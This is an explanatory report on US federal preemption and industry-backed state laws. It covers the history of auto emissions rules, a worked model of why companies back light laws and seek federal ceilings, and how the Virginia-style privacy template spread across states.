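# Industry-backed state laws and federal preemption, from data privacy to frontier AI

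## How federal law overrides state law

In the United States, federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress and the states can both regulate most kinds of business, and when their rules conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives priority to the federal rule. In data privacy and several related areas, technology companies have supported state laws milder than the ones they feared, promoted the same text in other states, and asked Congress for a national rule that no state may exceed. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of the most capable AI models have since backed state laws on AI safety. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted no AI safety rules of its own. What it could do to the state laws depends on a few legal rules.

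The clearest way for Congress to override state law is express preemption, in which it writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for legislators, gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", so a state cannot cap air fares.

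Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve, even if the federal law has no preemption clause. The Supreme Court once gave the example of a federal ban on avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8 percent. Nobody could legally sell an avocado under both, so the state ban would give way.

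Field preemption is the broadest form. It applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate it, even with rules that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is one example.

### Floor and ceiling

Suppose a state requires companies to undergo an annual audit, and Congress then passes a law that requires them only to publish reports. If the federal law is a floor, states may require more than it does. Companies in that state must publish reports and still undergo the audit, and companies in states with no law of their own must now publish reports too. If the federal law is a ceiling, states may not require more than it does. Companies in the first state must publish reports but no longer need an audit, and no other state can require one. People in the first state then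 have less protection than they had before Congress acted, even though the federal reporting requirement is identical in both cases.

Congress often sets a ceiling by forbidding state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. Such a clause can override state rules even when companies could comply with both sets, as the Supreme Court held in 2012 when it struck down California's slaughterhouse rules. A state law that repeated the federal reporting duty would probably survive, and on the Court's reading of similar clauses, the state could even let injured people claim damages when a company violates it.

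Congress might also say nothing about the audit. A company can publish a report and undergo an audit, so it could comply with both laws and would have to argue instead that audits frustrate the purpose of the federal law. That argument sometimes works. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately left manufacturers a choice among restraint systems, even though the preemption clause in the car safety statute did not cover the suit. Eleven years later, a carmaker made much the same argument about rear seatbelts and lost. A company that wants federal law to limit what states can require therefore has good reason to seek a statute that says so explicitly.

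Floors have been the normal choice, and Buzbee (2009) described ceilings as far less common. The argument for a ceiling is certainty, since a manufacturer can plan around one rule without watching dozens of legislatures and courts. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, took that argument seriously but thought it overlooked the chance that the one rule is wrong or becomes wrong. A ceiling leaves the decision to one institution at one time, and if that institution misjudges the risk or doesn't update its rule, no one else can correct it. This objection is stronger when the regulated technology changes quickly.

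### The parts of a preemption clause

Many federal statutes set a floor for state law on some subjects and a ceiling on others. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit bureaus, generally leaves state law alone unless it is inconsistent with the federal rules, but it bars states from adding any rules on a list of subjects. Welborn (2003), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, reviewed that list for Congress. The clause is a good example because it contains all four parts that determine how much state law is displaced: the subject it covers, the state laws it exempts, its expiry date and the federal duty that replaces state law.

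The credit statute lists fairly specific subjects, such as the time a bureau has to deal with a disputed entry and the notice a lender owes someone it turns down because of a credit report. Small differences in wording can greatly change how much state law a clause displaces. Courts read "related to" broadly, and under the airline statute that phrase displaced state guidelines on fare advertising. "Covering" is narrower. Under a railroad statute that uses the word, federal speed limits blocked a claim that a train was going too fast, but the same claimants could still sue over inadequate warning devices at the crossing. A clause that displaces state "requirements" usually displaces negligence suits as well as statutes, unless Congress indicates otherwise.

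Congress can use exemptions to preserve individual states' laws. The credit statute exempted Massachusetts and California provisions on the duties of firms that supply information to credit bureaus, and a Vermont provision on sharing data between affiliated companies. It exempted these provisions only as they stood in 1996, so the exemptions did not leave the states free to toughen them later.

The credit clause was also temporary. It was due to expire at the end of 2003, after which states could have passed stricter laws as long as each new law included a statement that it supplemented the federal act. That September, the Congressional Research Service (2003) wrote that Congress could let the clause expire, renew some or all of it for another term, or make it permanent. Congress made it permanent and extended it to several subjects connected with identity theft. The same act gave consumers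 some new federal protections but kept states from regaining the power they would have had when the clause expired. A sunset therefore forces Congress to revisit the question but doesn't guarantee that authority will return to the states. How soon Congress should revisit it depends on the technology, and Bullock (2025) suggested in *AI Federalism* that even three years might be too long for AI, since ChatGPT had not been released three years earlier.

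Finally, Congress replaces the state duty with a federal one. Federal law requires a credit bureau to reinvestigate a disputed entry within 30 days, or up to 45 if the consumer sends more information during that period. A state cannot shorten the deadline to 20 days, but its residents are still protected by the federal deadline.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or AI systems for ten years (quoted in Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). It had a few exceptions, notably for laws that do not single out AI, but its scope was very broad and it created no federal duties to replace the state laws it blocked. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

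*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews a century of new technologies and finds that Congress does not typically displace state law without putting a federal rule in its place. The airline statute is a partial exception, since Congress was deregulating fares and did not want states to regulate them either. But the statute was narrow, and Bullock points out that it left in place state law on matters such as damaged luggage and airport zoning. Bullock's rule of thumb is that the state law Congress displaces should match the federal policy it adopts. If Congress protects whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, it can displace state whistleblower laws for those companies but has no reason to displace state rules on self-driving cars.

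### Why states go first

Congress has long been slow to legislate on technology. In late 2025, a Republican bill needed at least seven Democratic votes to get past a Senate filibuster. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls the states "regulators of first resort" because Congress is slow. States may also learn of problems sooner. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, critics of the AI moratorium argued that local officials are often the first to receive complaints when a school adopts facial recognition or a landlord adopts a screening algorithm. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 laws dealing directly with AI in 2024, most of them narrow ones on matters like faked sexual images and political advertising.

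A state law can shape a federal one in several ways, including by supplying text. Definitions and thresholds are tedious to write, so legislators copy them freely. A Connecticut bill on algorithmic discrimination died in 2024 after the governor threatened a veto, but Kohler traces Colorado's law of the same year to it. Drafters in Congress also borrow. They often reuse the wording of older preemption clauses, and courts tend to give that wording the meaning it already had.

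A state law also provides evidence that companies can comply. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, over the industry's opposition. Carmakers then argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to follow. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits, the carmakers asked for a national standard, and in 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules while letting California apply for a waiver. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the industry had found that it could tolerate two standards but not more. They think federal action is most likely around that point, when state laws have begun to multiply and companies are more worried about the next one than about what Congress might do.

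A state law also gives that state's members of Congress something to defend. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Both opponents were from California, whose privacy statute the bill would have overridden. One of them, Anna Eshoo, proposed making the bill a minimum standard that states could exceed. The committee's chairman, Frank Pallone, refused because he expected to lose Republican votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022). Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, later came out against overriding her state's law. By then the bill's sponsors had offered California's privacy agency the power to enforce the federal rules. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* argued that the state's pride in its own statute was standing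 in the way of a strong national one. That may be fair, but a state with no statute would have had much less to bargain with.

Being the first state to act can also backfire. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal act that barred state labelling rules and replaced them with a far weaker standard.

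### Who enforces the law

A legal duty puts little burden on a company if nobody is likely to enforce it. Legislators can assign enforcement to the state attorney general, a specialised agency, or the public. The public enforces a statute through a private right of action, which lets a person sue a company for breaking it without waiting for an official to act. States can also keep the power to enforce rules after losing the power to make them. When Congress took over nutrition labelling, it let states enforce the federal rules but not change them.

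Illinois's biometric privacy law shows how much a company's liability can depend on who may enforce a law. Since 2008 it has required companies to get written consent before they collect a fingerprint or a face scan. Two other states imitated it, Capitol News Illinois reports, but only Illinois lets individuals sue. The National Law Review puts the damages at as much as $1,000 per violation if the company was negligent, and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. An employer that negligently fingerprints 2,000 workers without consent therefore risks $2 million, even if each worker counts as a single violation.

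For years hardly anyone sued. Lawsuits rose sharply after the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that plaintiffs need not show actual harm, and more than 2,000 have been filed since about 2018. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action filed in 2015. By the time it shut down its facial recognition system, the duty to get consent was more than ten years old. The shutdown came some months after the settlement was approved, according to The Record.

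The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *A Bad Match* (2021) calls the Illinois statute a "litigation magnet", and the Chamber's Institute for Legal Reform argues that agencies balance deterrence and innovation better than class-action lawyers do. The Chamber speaks for the likely defendants, but it is right that people can now collect damages without having lost any money. Whether that is a flaw depends on what counts as the injury. Plaintiffs answer that a person cannot replace a fingerprint the way they can, with some trouble, replace a stolen social security number.

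Many state privacy laws also soften public enforcement with a right to cure, a period in which a company can fix a violation and escape a penalty. Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025) puts the usual length at 30, 60 or 90 days. The Network Advertising Initiative's *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws* describes temporary rights to cure as leniency for businesses still learning the rules, and several states have let theirs expire. While the right is in force, a company can wait for a letter before it complies, and the public may never hear of the violation. New Jersey's privacy law took effect in January 2025 with a 30-day right to cure, and Regulatory Oversight's *Data Privacy Law Enforcement* (2026) found that for more than a year none of the state's enforcement work under it became public. But a company that receives a letter may still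 have to pay. Connecticut's attorney general sent one to the ticket seller TicketNetwork in November 2023 over an unclear and incomplete privacy notice, and McGuireWoods' *State AGs Step Up Enforcement* (2025) records that the company later paid a settlement.

A company can accept a long list of demanding duties if only an attorney general can enforce them and must first notify the company in writing, but strongly oppose a short list if any customer can sue. Both the duties and the choice of enforcer are negotiable while a bill is moving through a state legislature, and a company can ask for concessions in exchange for its support. That support may mean the company accepts regulation, or it may be a way to limit future regulation.

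## Why a company would support a law that regulates it

Most companies would rather have no regulation than some. But a company that expects a strict law may prefer a mild one, and a company that sells in every state may prefer a single federal law to a growing number of state laws. Scholars developed this argument by studying air pollution, long before any state regulated AI. The same history shows that companies that ask Congress to take over from the states often get less than they hoped.

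### Carmakers and the first federal air pollution laws

Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985) argue in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* that federal environmental laws came partly from industries' efforts to escape state regulation, not simply from a well-meaning Congress. In their account, a few states first regulate an industry, each in its own way. Other states follow, the rules get stricter, and eventually the industry asks for a federal law that overrides them. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call this "defensive preemption theory". According to their summary of the 1985 article, the car and soft coal industries helped bring about the first significant federal air pollution laws because they wanted to escape state laws that were inconsistent and getting stricter.

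The evidence that carmakers supported federal regulation is better for 1967 than for 1965, when Congress passed its first act on vehicle emissions. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, the industry at that time opposed any programme that might raise costs and reduce sales, and urged more research instead. The warning about conflicting state rules came from a government official, James Quigley, who told senators that if he made cars, separate laws in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania would be the last thing he wanted. The National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources* reports that Congress relied mainly on his testimony when it provided for national standards.

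By 1967, with other states preparing to follow California, the manufacturers were asking for a national standard, as the 1985 theory would predict. Congress at first favoured overriding all fifty states, but California's delegation won the state the right to a waiver. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, because many were struggling to meet federal deadlines for cleaner air. Those states had to copy the standards exactly, and in 1990 Congress added that no state could force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle" that differed from both the California car and the federal one. A federal appeals court observed that the manufacturers had sought a single standard because they feared 51, and ended up with two.

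Both standards also kept getting stricter. Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, counts at least nine rounds of emissions standards, in which California typically moved first and the federal government followed within a year or two. Between the mid-1960s and 1990, California's efforts led to standards that cut three major pollutants by more than 90 percent. The ceiling did much more to limit how many different cars a company had to build than how clean those cars had to be.

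Congress could raise the standard without California's help. In 1970 President Nixon called for a stronger Clean Air Act, and Senator Edmund Muskie, who also had presidential ambitions, pushed through an even stronger one. *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, recounts that Elliott and his co-authors called this a "politicians' dilemma", in which the two men produced a law "more stringent than either of them would have preferred". The act kept the ban on separate state standards for new cars, so carmakers still had most of the uniformity they had asked for in 1967, but they had to meet much stricter standards. A company that persuades Congress to take over a subject can't be sure that Congress will stay as lenient as it was at first.

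### Climate law, where both sides went to Congress

DeShazo and Freeman extended the theory by asking when an industry and its critics will want federal law at the same time. Environmentalists usually want floors because they worry that states will weaken their rules to attract business or pollution will cross state lines. Industry wants ceilings, for the reason Elliott and his co-authors gave.

DeShazo and Freeman thought companies and environmentalists would both seek a federal climate law, even though climate change did not fit the usual arguments for a floor. State climate laws exposed companies to differing rules and still left environmentalists dissatisfied. DeShazo and Freeman called this convergence the "regulatory sweet spot". The two sides could also accept the same kind of regulation. Greenhouse gases do little harm specific to the place where a company emits them, so environmentalists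 were more willing than usual to let companies trade emission permits, and companies liked trading because it was cheap. DeShazo and Freeman expected federal climate legislation to include such a system before long.

Preemption soon became part of the bargaining. John Dingell and Rick Boucher, two leading House Democrats on energy policy, presented it as politically necessary to pass a climate bill, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change*. The House passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which included permit trading, in 2009. But its supporters could not get it through the Senate, even though Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, as Legal Planet's *The Three Faces of US Climate Law* (2023) recounts. Democrats lost that control in the 2010 midterm elections, and the bill's supporters did not get a second chance.

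DeShazo and Freeman were right about the form of the legislation but too optimistic about its passage. Their theory explains why interest groups ask for a federal law, but such a law still needs enough votes in Congress. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, attributes the failure to the number of states that would have lost money. A few states relied heavily on hydroelectric and nuclear power and would have gained an advantage over the rest. Most burned more coal or gas and would have been worse off for years, with few local benefits.

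Carlson accepts that industry pressure may explain some federal laws, but she thinks it cannot explain why the states acted on climate change. In her account, federal law led to state action, rather than the other way round. Federal law had given California special authority over car emissions, so the state had decades of experience regulating them when it set the country's first greenhouse gas limits for cars, which it modelled on its existing pollution rules. A group of northeastern states likewise built their carbon market on a commission that Congress had set up in 1990 to deal with ozone.

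If Carlson is right, a partial ceiling can lead to more state regulation later. The exception that got the 1967 act through Congress helped sustain a California regulator that was still writing new rules after forty years, and at least fifteen states said they would adopt its greenhouse gas limits. But the federal government could still block those limits, because California needed a waiver for them. The Environmental Protection Agency refused the waiver in December 2007.

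### A worked example

Supporting a law can cost a company less than fighting it. Suppose a state is considering a strict law that would cost the company 100 and a light one that would cost it 20. If the company opposes both, the strict law passes with probability 0.6; otherwise neither passes and the company pays nothing. Its expected cost is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If it backs the light law, that law passes with probability 0.9 and the strict one with probability 0.1, so its expected cost is (0.9 × 20) + (0.1 × 100) = 28.

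The company saves 32 by supporting a law it would rather not have, but the saving depends on how likely the strict law is to pass. If that chance were only 0.2 and the other numbers stayed the same, opposing everything would cost 20 and would be the better choice. The two choices cost the same when the chance is 0.28.

Residents may gain or lose from the company's support, which guarantees them some law but cuts their chance of getting the strict one from 0.6 to 0.1. On average they gain if the light law provides more than about 56 percent of the strict law's benefit, so a company acting entirely in its own interest can still leave the public better off.

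In a second stage, after the light law has passed, other states copy it, and each adds one duty that costs the company another 10. The company sells the same product and follows the same practices nationwide, so it already meets the light law's requirements in every state. Congress can copy the light law as a ceiling, copy it as a floor, or do nothing. A ceiling cancels the extra duties and brings the cost back to 20, while a floor leaves them in force. The table shows the expected cost of backing the light law, including the 0.1 chance that the strict law passed instead and the company's cost stayed at 100.

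| What Congress does | No extra duties | Two extra duties | Four extra duties | Six extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the light law as a ceiling | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Copies it as a floor | 28 | 46 | 64 | 82 |
| Does nothing | 28 | 46 | 64 | 82 |

Without a ceiling, the strategy backfires at the fourth extra duty, when its expected cost reaches 64, compared with 60 for opposing everything. With more duties, the strategy can still be better than opposition if a ceiling is likely enough. For example, with six extra duties and a 50% chance that Congress imposes a ceiling, the expected cost is 55.

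That comparison assumes that defeating the first bill would have kept other states from acting. If they would have imposed duties costing 40 anyway, opposing everything would have cost 60 + (0.4 × 40) = 76, and backing the light law would still be cheaper at 64. So the strategy backfires mainly when the light law itself prompts other states to legislate, by giving them a text to copy and evidence that companies can comply with it.

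A federal floor would cost this company the same as having no federal law. It would add costs only for competitors that don't yet follow the light law. A company that only wants to limit its own costs therefore has good reason to lobby for a ceiling but none to lobby for a floor.

### Other reasons to support a law

A company might support regulation because it wants the safety benefit. Its executives may think the risk is serious, or they may worry that a competitor's accident would turn the public against the whole industry. If so, the company should support useful requirements even when no stricter bill threatens it. It might still prefer one national rule, but it should care how strong that rule is and object less when a state has a good reason to go further.

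Another possible motive is to burden smaller rivals. An audit that costs $1 million hardly matters to a company with $10 billion in revenue but could be a serious burden for one with $10 million. A company with this motive is likely to favour duties whose cost doesn't vary much with company size, such as audits and regular filings, and to resist exemptions for small firms. It gains much less from a law that covers only the largest companies.

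A company may also want its competitors to do what it already does. It should then favour a law close to its current practice, applied as widely as possible. A floor, or minimum standard, would be enough for this purpose. Johnston explains the Clean Air Act in roughly this way. He argues that by 1970 the older industrial states were already regulating their pollution, and that industry and labour there supported national minimum standards because these would also raise costs in less developed states competing for factories.

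Johnston's account and the 1985 theory seem to conflict, since one has industry asking for a floor and the other for a ceiling, but the Clean Air Act contains both. As the National Academies explain, it generally lets states set stricter rules for pollution sources such as factories, but leaves rules for new cars mainly to the federal government. Factory owners and carmakers had reason to want different things. A factory is subject to one state's rules, and its owner worries about competitors in states with laxer ones. A carmaker sells in all fifty states and worries about how many different rules it will face and how strict they will become. AI developers that offer the same models nationwide are closer to the carmaker, although a developer that already tests its models thoroughly might share the factory owner's interest in making others do the same.

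A company may also support a law to repair its reputation after a scandal, by publicly accepting regulation. A company with this motive would probably announce its support prominently and soon after the scandal, and it would have less reason to negotiate over definitions or promote the text in other states.

Even the demand for a ceiling has a more innocent explanation: complying with many different rules is expensive. Dwyer (1997), in *The Role of State Law in an Era of Federal Preemption*, observes that Congress rarely shuts states out of environmental policy completely, and that when it does, the subject is usually nuclear waste or a product sold nationwide. He thinks the reason is plain for cars, since fifty sets of emissions standards would be hugely inefficient. On this reading, Congress could have sided with the carmakers in 1967 simply because they were right about the cost.

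The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes weakening state environmental rules, is more suspicious. It notes that when companies complain about a patchwork, the state rules are almost always tougher than federal law, and it concludes that the companies really want weaker regulation. That evidence is less damning than it sounds, because where a federal minimum already applies, a state can only add to a company's duties by being tougher, so there is little else to complain about. A more revealing test is whether a company would accept a fairly strict national rule in exchange for uniformity. If differences between states are its main problem, it should be willing to.

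### Five tests

These motives can overlap, and companies have little reason to advertise the less flattering ones. Their conduct is better evidence. A company is following the defensive strategy in full if it meets five tests:

1. **The company shaped the text.** Evidence could include a draft it supplied or amendments it won. An endorsement of a finished bill is not enough.
2. **The text was lighter than the live alternative.** The alternative has to be a bill or ballot measure that the state could realistically have adopted. "Lighter" covers enforcement as well as duties, so a text can qualify because it leaves out a private right of action.
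3. **The company or its allies carried the same text to other states.** Virginia's privacy law, for instance, became a template for other legislatures. Legislators also copy one another unprompted, so similar wording alone does not show that a company spread it.
4. **The company cited those laws as the basis for a federal rule.** OpenAI has been unusually open about this step, which is part of what it calls reverse federalism.
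5. **The federal rule it sought was a ceiling.** The wording of the preemption clause matters more here than a general call for a national standard.

Some of these tests are much easier to meet than others. Companies routinely ask for milder terms in bills, so helping to produce a lighter one may just be ordinary lobbying. Seeking a ceiling is stronger evidence of a deliberate strategy, because in the worked example only a ceiling protects the company from later state laws. But a company that only wants uniform rules would seek one too. The evidence is strongest when the same company helped to write a light law, promoted it elsewhere and then asked Congress to stop states from going beyond it.

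Two kinds of behaviour would count against that conclusion. The first is support for duties beyond the template. If a company backs a law that requires only published reports and later supports another state's proposal to add independent audits, it is accepting a burden that the strategy was supposed to avoid. The exception is when an even stricter bill is pending, because the audit proposal may then be the less demanding option.

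The other is acceptance of a federal floor, which leaves the company exposed to whatever requirements states add next. A company gives up something valuable if it accepts a floor while Congress might still pass a ceiling. Once Congress has rejected a ceiling, the company may only be settling for what it can get.

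## How one privacy statute spread from state to state

California passed the first broad state privacy law in 2018. It let people find out what data a company held about them and make the company delete it or stop selling it. Legislators moved quickly because a stricter measure was about to go on the ballot, and its sponsors withdrew it once the law passed. Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws*, an advocacy paper from a civil rights group, contrasts that origin with industry's role in drafting later state laws.

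In 2020 California's voters approved a second initiative. According to The Markup's *New Privacy Laws Are Coming, but They May Not Be Privacy-Friendly* (2021), it created a privacy agency and required companies to honour a "global opt out", which lets a person refuse the sale of their data on every website at once. A milder law from Virginia spread instead, although Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, had predicted that California's law would "sweep the country".

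### The failed bill in Washington State

Virginia's law takes much of its structure from the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Microsoft supported in its home state in 2019. *Laboratories of Capture*, a study by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the campaign group Issue One, reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, telephoned legislators himself, and that Ryan Harkins, one of the company's policy directors, marked up the final draft and crossed out sections he disliked. The state attorney general's office asked for a private right of action, but legislators left it out.

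The bill died that April. Legislators kept reintroducing it, but local privacy groups opposed it and it kept failing (Feathers and Ng, 2022, *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*). Other states used its framework, though. *Framework debate shows as Kentucky nears comprehensive privacy law* (2024), published by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers, traced every state privacy law then enacted, except California's, to the original Washington bill.

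### Virginia's version

David Marsden, the state senator who sponsored Virginia's bill, told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. CPO Magazine describes the text as an Amazon draft with elements of the Washington bill. Marsden introduced it on January 13, 2021, and a Senate committee approved it 13 to 0 two weeks later, according to IAPP's *Va. Senate committee advances data privacy bill* (2021). Microsoft and Amazon testified in favour of the bill, which both chambers had passed by early March.

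Marsden relied on the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, for what he called neutral answers to technical questions. Zeng and colleagues report that Amazon had referred him to the forum and told him that the company helped fund it. The forum says that large technology companies provide only a small percentage of its funding and that donors don't set its agenda. Kaminski, a law professor, told The Register (2022) that it was inaccurate to treat the views of Stacey Gray, the forum's expert, as those of big tech. The think tank's funding matters less than who wrote the draft, which Marsden doesn't dispute.

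Marsden's defence was that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the bill very weak and urged Virginians to object before a House committee met, but its opposition doesn't show that anyone had a stronger bill ready. If Marsden is right, Virginia had no alternative, and Amazon's draft gave residents rights they would otherwise have lacked. The draft mattered more in other states, where legislators might have copied California instead.

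Virginia's law lets people see, correct, delete and copy their data. They can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated profiling, but a company may use their data for these purposes until they tell it to stop. Consumer advocates wanted an opt-in rule, which would make the company ask first, but California's act mostly uses opt-out too. The table compares Virginia's law as passed with California's act as amended in 2020.

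| Clause | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the sale of data | Opt out, with one signal for all websites | Opt out, one company at a time |
| What counts as a sale | An exchange for money or anything else of value | An exchange for money |
| Personal data | Data about a person or household, including employees | Data about a person, but not as an employee |
| Sensitive data, such as health records | People can limit its use | Companies need consent first |
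| Public enforcement | A privacy agency and the attorney general | The attorney general |
| Private lawsuits | Only over data breaches | None |
| Right to cure | No guaranteed period since 2023 | 30 days, with no sunset |

Whether people can refuse the sale of their data can depend on how their state defines a sale. Suppose an app gives its users' data to an analytics firm in exchange for free software. California treats that as a sale, so users can refuse it. Virginia counts only exchanges for money as sales, so the right to refuse does not apply there, although users could still opt out of any targeted advertising that followed.

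Virginia's rule on sensitive data is the stricter of the two because companies must ask for consent first, but its law has much weaker enforcement.

### Tracing the copies

The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, reviewed legislation, committee testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states for its April 2021 article *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws*. Fourteen of those states had bills that used Virginia's framework or a weaker one.

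A bill counted toward the 14 if it let companies track people until they opted out and gave people no right to sue, or if it said nothing about these points. It could count even if it shared no wording with Virginia's law and its sponsor had never met a lobbyist. Sponsors in Illinois and Kentucky told The Markup that they had not consulted the industry, but had looked at what other states were doing and settled on much the same framework. The reporter did find direct links between lobbying and the industry's preferred terms in Connecticut, Florida, Oklahoma and Washington. The count is therefore good evidence that the framework was spreading, but it doesn't show that companies spread it in all 14 states.

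A year later Feathers and Ng counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms in the 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021. All had worked for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft or one of two industry groups while a bill was pending. Records were missing in several states, so the true number is probably higher. But many states don't make lobbyists name the bills they work on, and some of the 445 may have worked only on other issues, such as taxes or warehouses. Feathers and Ng concede that nobody can quantify how much the lobbying changed the laws. They also found that 75 of the lobbyists were affiliated with a single California firm, which is better evidence of a coordinated campaign than the total.

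Zeng and colleagues examined seven states more closely: Washington, Virginia, Connecticut, Alaska, Utah, Montana and Maine. They watched recordings of hearings and compared lobbying before and after each bill appeared. Some increases look enormous only because companies had spent so little before. Microsoft's spending in Montana, for example, rose by 19,000 percent, to $40,000. Most disclosures also cover everything a company lobbied on, and the study has no comparison group of states that the industry left alone.

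Maine's records are better because clients there must report which bills they lobbied on. In 2024 legislators considered two privacy bills. One limited the data companies could collect and let people sue. The other followed the Virginia and Connecticut laws, and lobbyists for Meta and the cable company Charter had helped write its first draft. The stricter bill generated 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. Meta spent about $20,000 in months when it reported lobbying only on these two bills. Neither bill passed, so the companies avoided the stricter law but didn't get the one they wanted.

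The best evidence about cause comes from sponsors, such as Marsden, who say where their text came from. Another sponsor, Utah state senator Kirk Cullimore, told Feathers and Ng that a lawyer for technology companies in California called him in late 2019 and later sent him suggested language. "I introduced the bill as that," he said. The bill took more than two years to pass, and at a hearing in February 2022 a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition helped him present a new version. According to Zeng and colleagues, the lobbyist told the committee he hoped that other states, and eventually Congress, would adopt Utah's approach.

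### The State Privacy and Security Coalition

The coalition's members are companies and trade groups, including Amazon, Google and Meta, along with telecoms and credit card companies. In The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield*, R.J. Cross of the consumer group PIRG dates the coalition to 2008, shortly after Illinois passed its biometric privacy law, which includes a private right of action. The coalition's priority is keeping that right out of other states' privacy laws, and Cross says it has persuaded legislators to drop it in "just about" every state where it has lobbied.

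The coalition's lobbyists testify at hearings, propose amendments and offer legislators an existing law to copy. In Hawaii, the coalition asked legislators to reject a bill because it departed too far from Virginia's law. In Maine, its spokesman, Andrew Kingman, argued that a "clear state privacy template" already covered nearly a quarter of the US population and that the state's stricter bill would isolate its economy. This argument became easier to make as more states adopted the template.

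Companies were often represented several times over. Microsoft commented on a bill in Alaska, and so did five groups it belongs to, including the Software Alliance, which it founded. Sara Love, a Maryland legislator, told The Record that this made opposition look broader than it was.

The coalition promoted different texts in different states. Advocates and legislators told The Record that lobbyists offered the Connecticut and Delaware laws to Democratic states and the weaker Virginia and Utah laws to Republican ones. In 2023, Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, wanted to copy Connecticut's law. Kingman praised the draft at a hearing but privately urged him to abandon the Connecticut model, Zeng and colleagues report. Zolnikov then learned that a technology lobbyist had asked Maryland to adopt Connecticut's law without changes, and he kept much of the stronger text.

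Companies resisted the Connecticut text in Montana even though they already had to comply with it elsewhere, which suggests that they cared more about getting the weakest law each legislature would accept than about uniform rules. They did sometimes insist on uniformity. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association that represents technology companies, complained that a Tennessee bill was merely close to the Virginia and Utah models and would still cost businesses too much, but he was also asking for a lighter law.

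### Connecticut

Before Connecticut took up a lighter privacy bill, Bob Duff, the Senate majority leader, introduced a strict one in 2020 with a private right of action. He said the hearing room was full of "every single lobbyist I've ever known in Hartford", there to defeat it. The bill failed, and so did a new version in 2021.

Besides technology companies, critics of the 2021 version included hospitals, health insurers, carmakers and retailers, according to Zeng and colleagues. The five largest technology companies spent around $600,000 on all their lobbying in the state between January 2019 and March 2021, according to The Markup. That is a small sum for companies of their size.

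Industry groups then backed a separate bill. Senator James Maroney, who co-chaired the committee responsible, told The Markup that the legislature's drafting office "took the Virginia language and applied Connecticut terminology". Duff said legislators went over the text with several large technology companies in a video call. The committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2021. Duff, who had given up on the stronger provisions, supported it.

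That bill did not become law either, but a revised one did in 2022. Maroney acknowledged that its final language was a compromise and that he had discussed it with Kingman. The law improved on Virginia's in several ways. For example, companies would eventually have to honour a browser's opt-out signal, and their right to cure violations would expire. Consumer Reports backed it, but only to stop something weaker from passing. The law still had no private right of action, which Duff had been trying to get since 2020.

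Here the companies clearly got a less strict text than Duff's bill. It is harder to say how much they changed the outcome, because Duff's bill might have failed without them. But they opposed it, supported a replacement and helped negotiate the final text, which Kingman later recommended to other states as "consumer-friendly".

Connecticut's 2022 privacy law was light, but the state strengthened it in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The amendments protect health data, let people contest some automated decisions and require companies to assess the effects of profiling. States that had treated the original law as a safe model could now copy a considerably stricter one.

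### Vermont

In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a bill that would have been among the strictest in the country. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) lists among the bill's provisions a ban on selling sensitive data, a limited private right of action, and a rule on data collection like Maryland's. Most state laws let a company collect whatever it reasonably needs for the purposes in its privacy notice. Maryland's law limits collection to what the customer's request requires. A torch app might be able to justify collecting contact lists under most state laws by disclosing a purpose that needs them, but not under Maryland's, because a torch doesn't need anyone's contacts.

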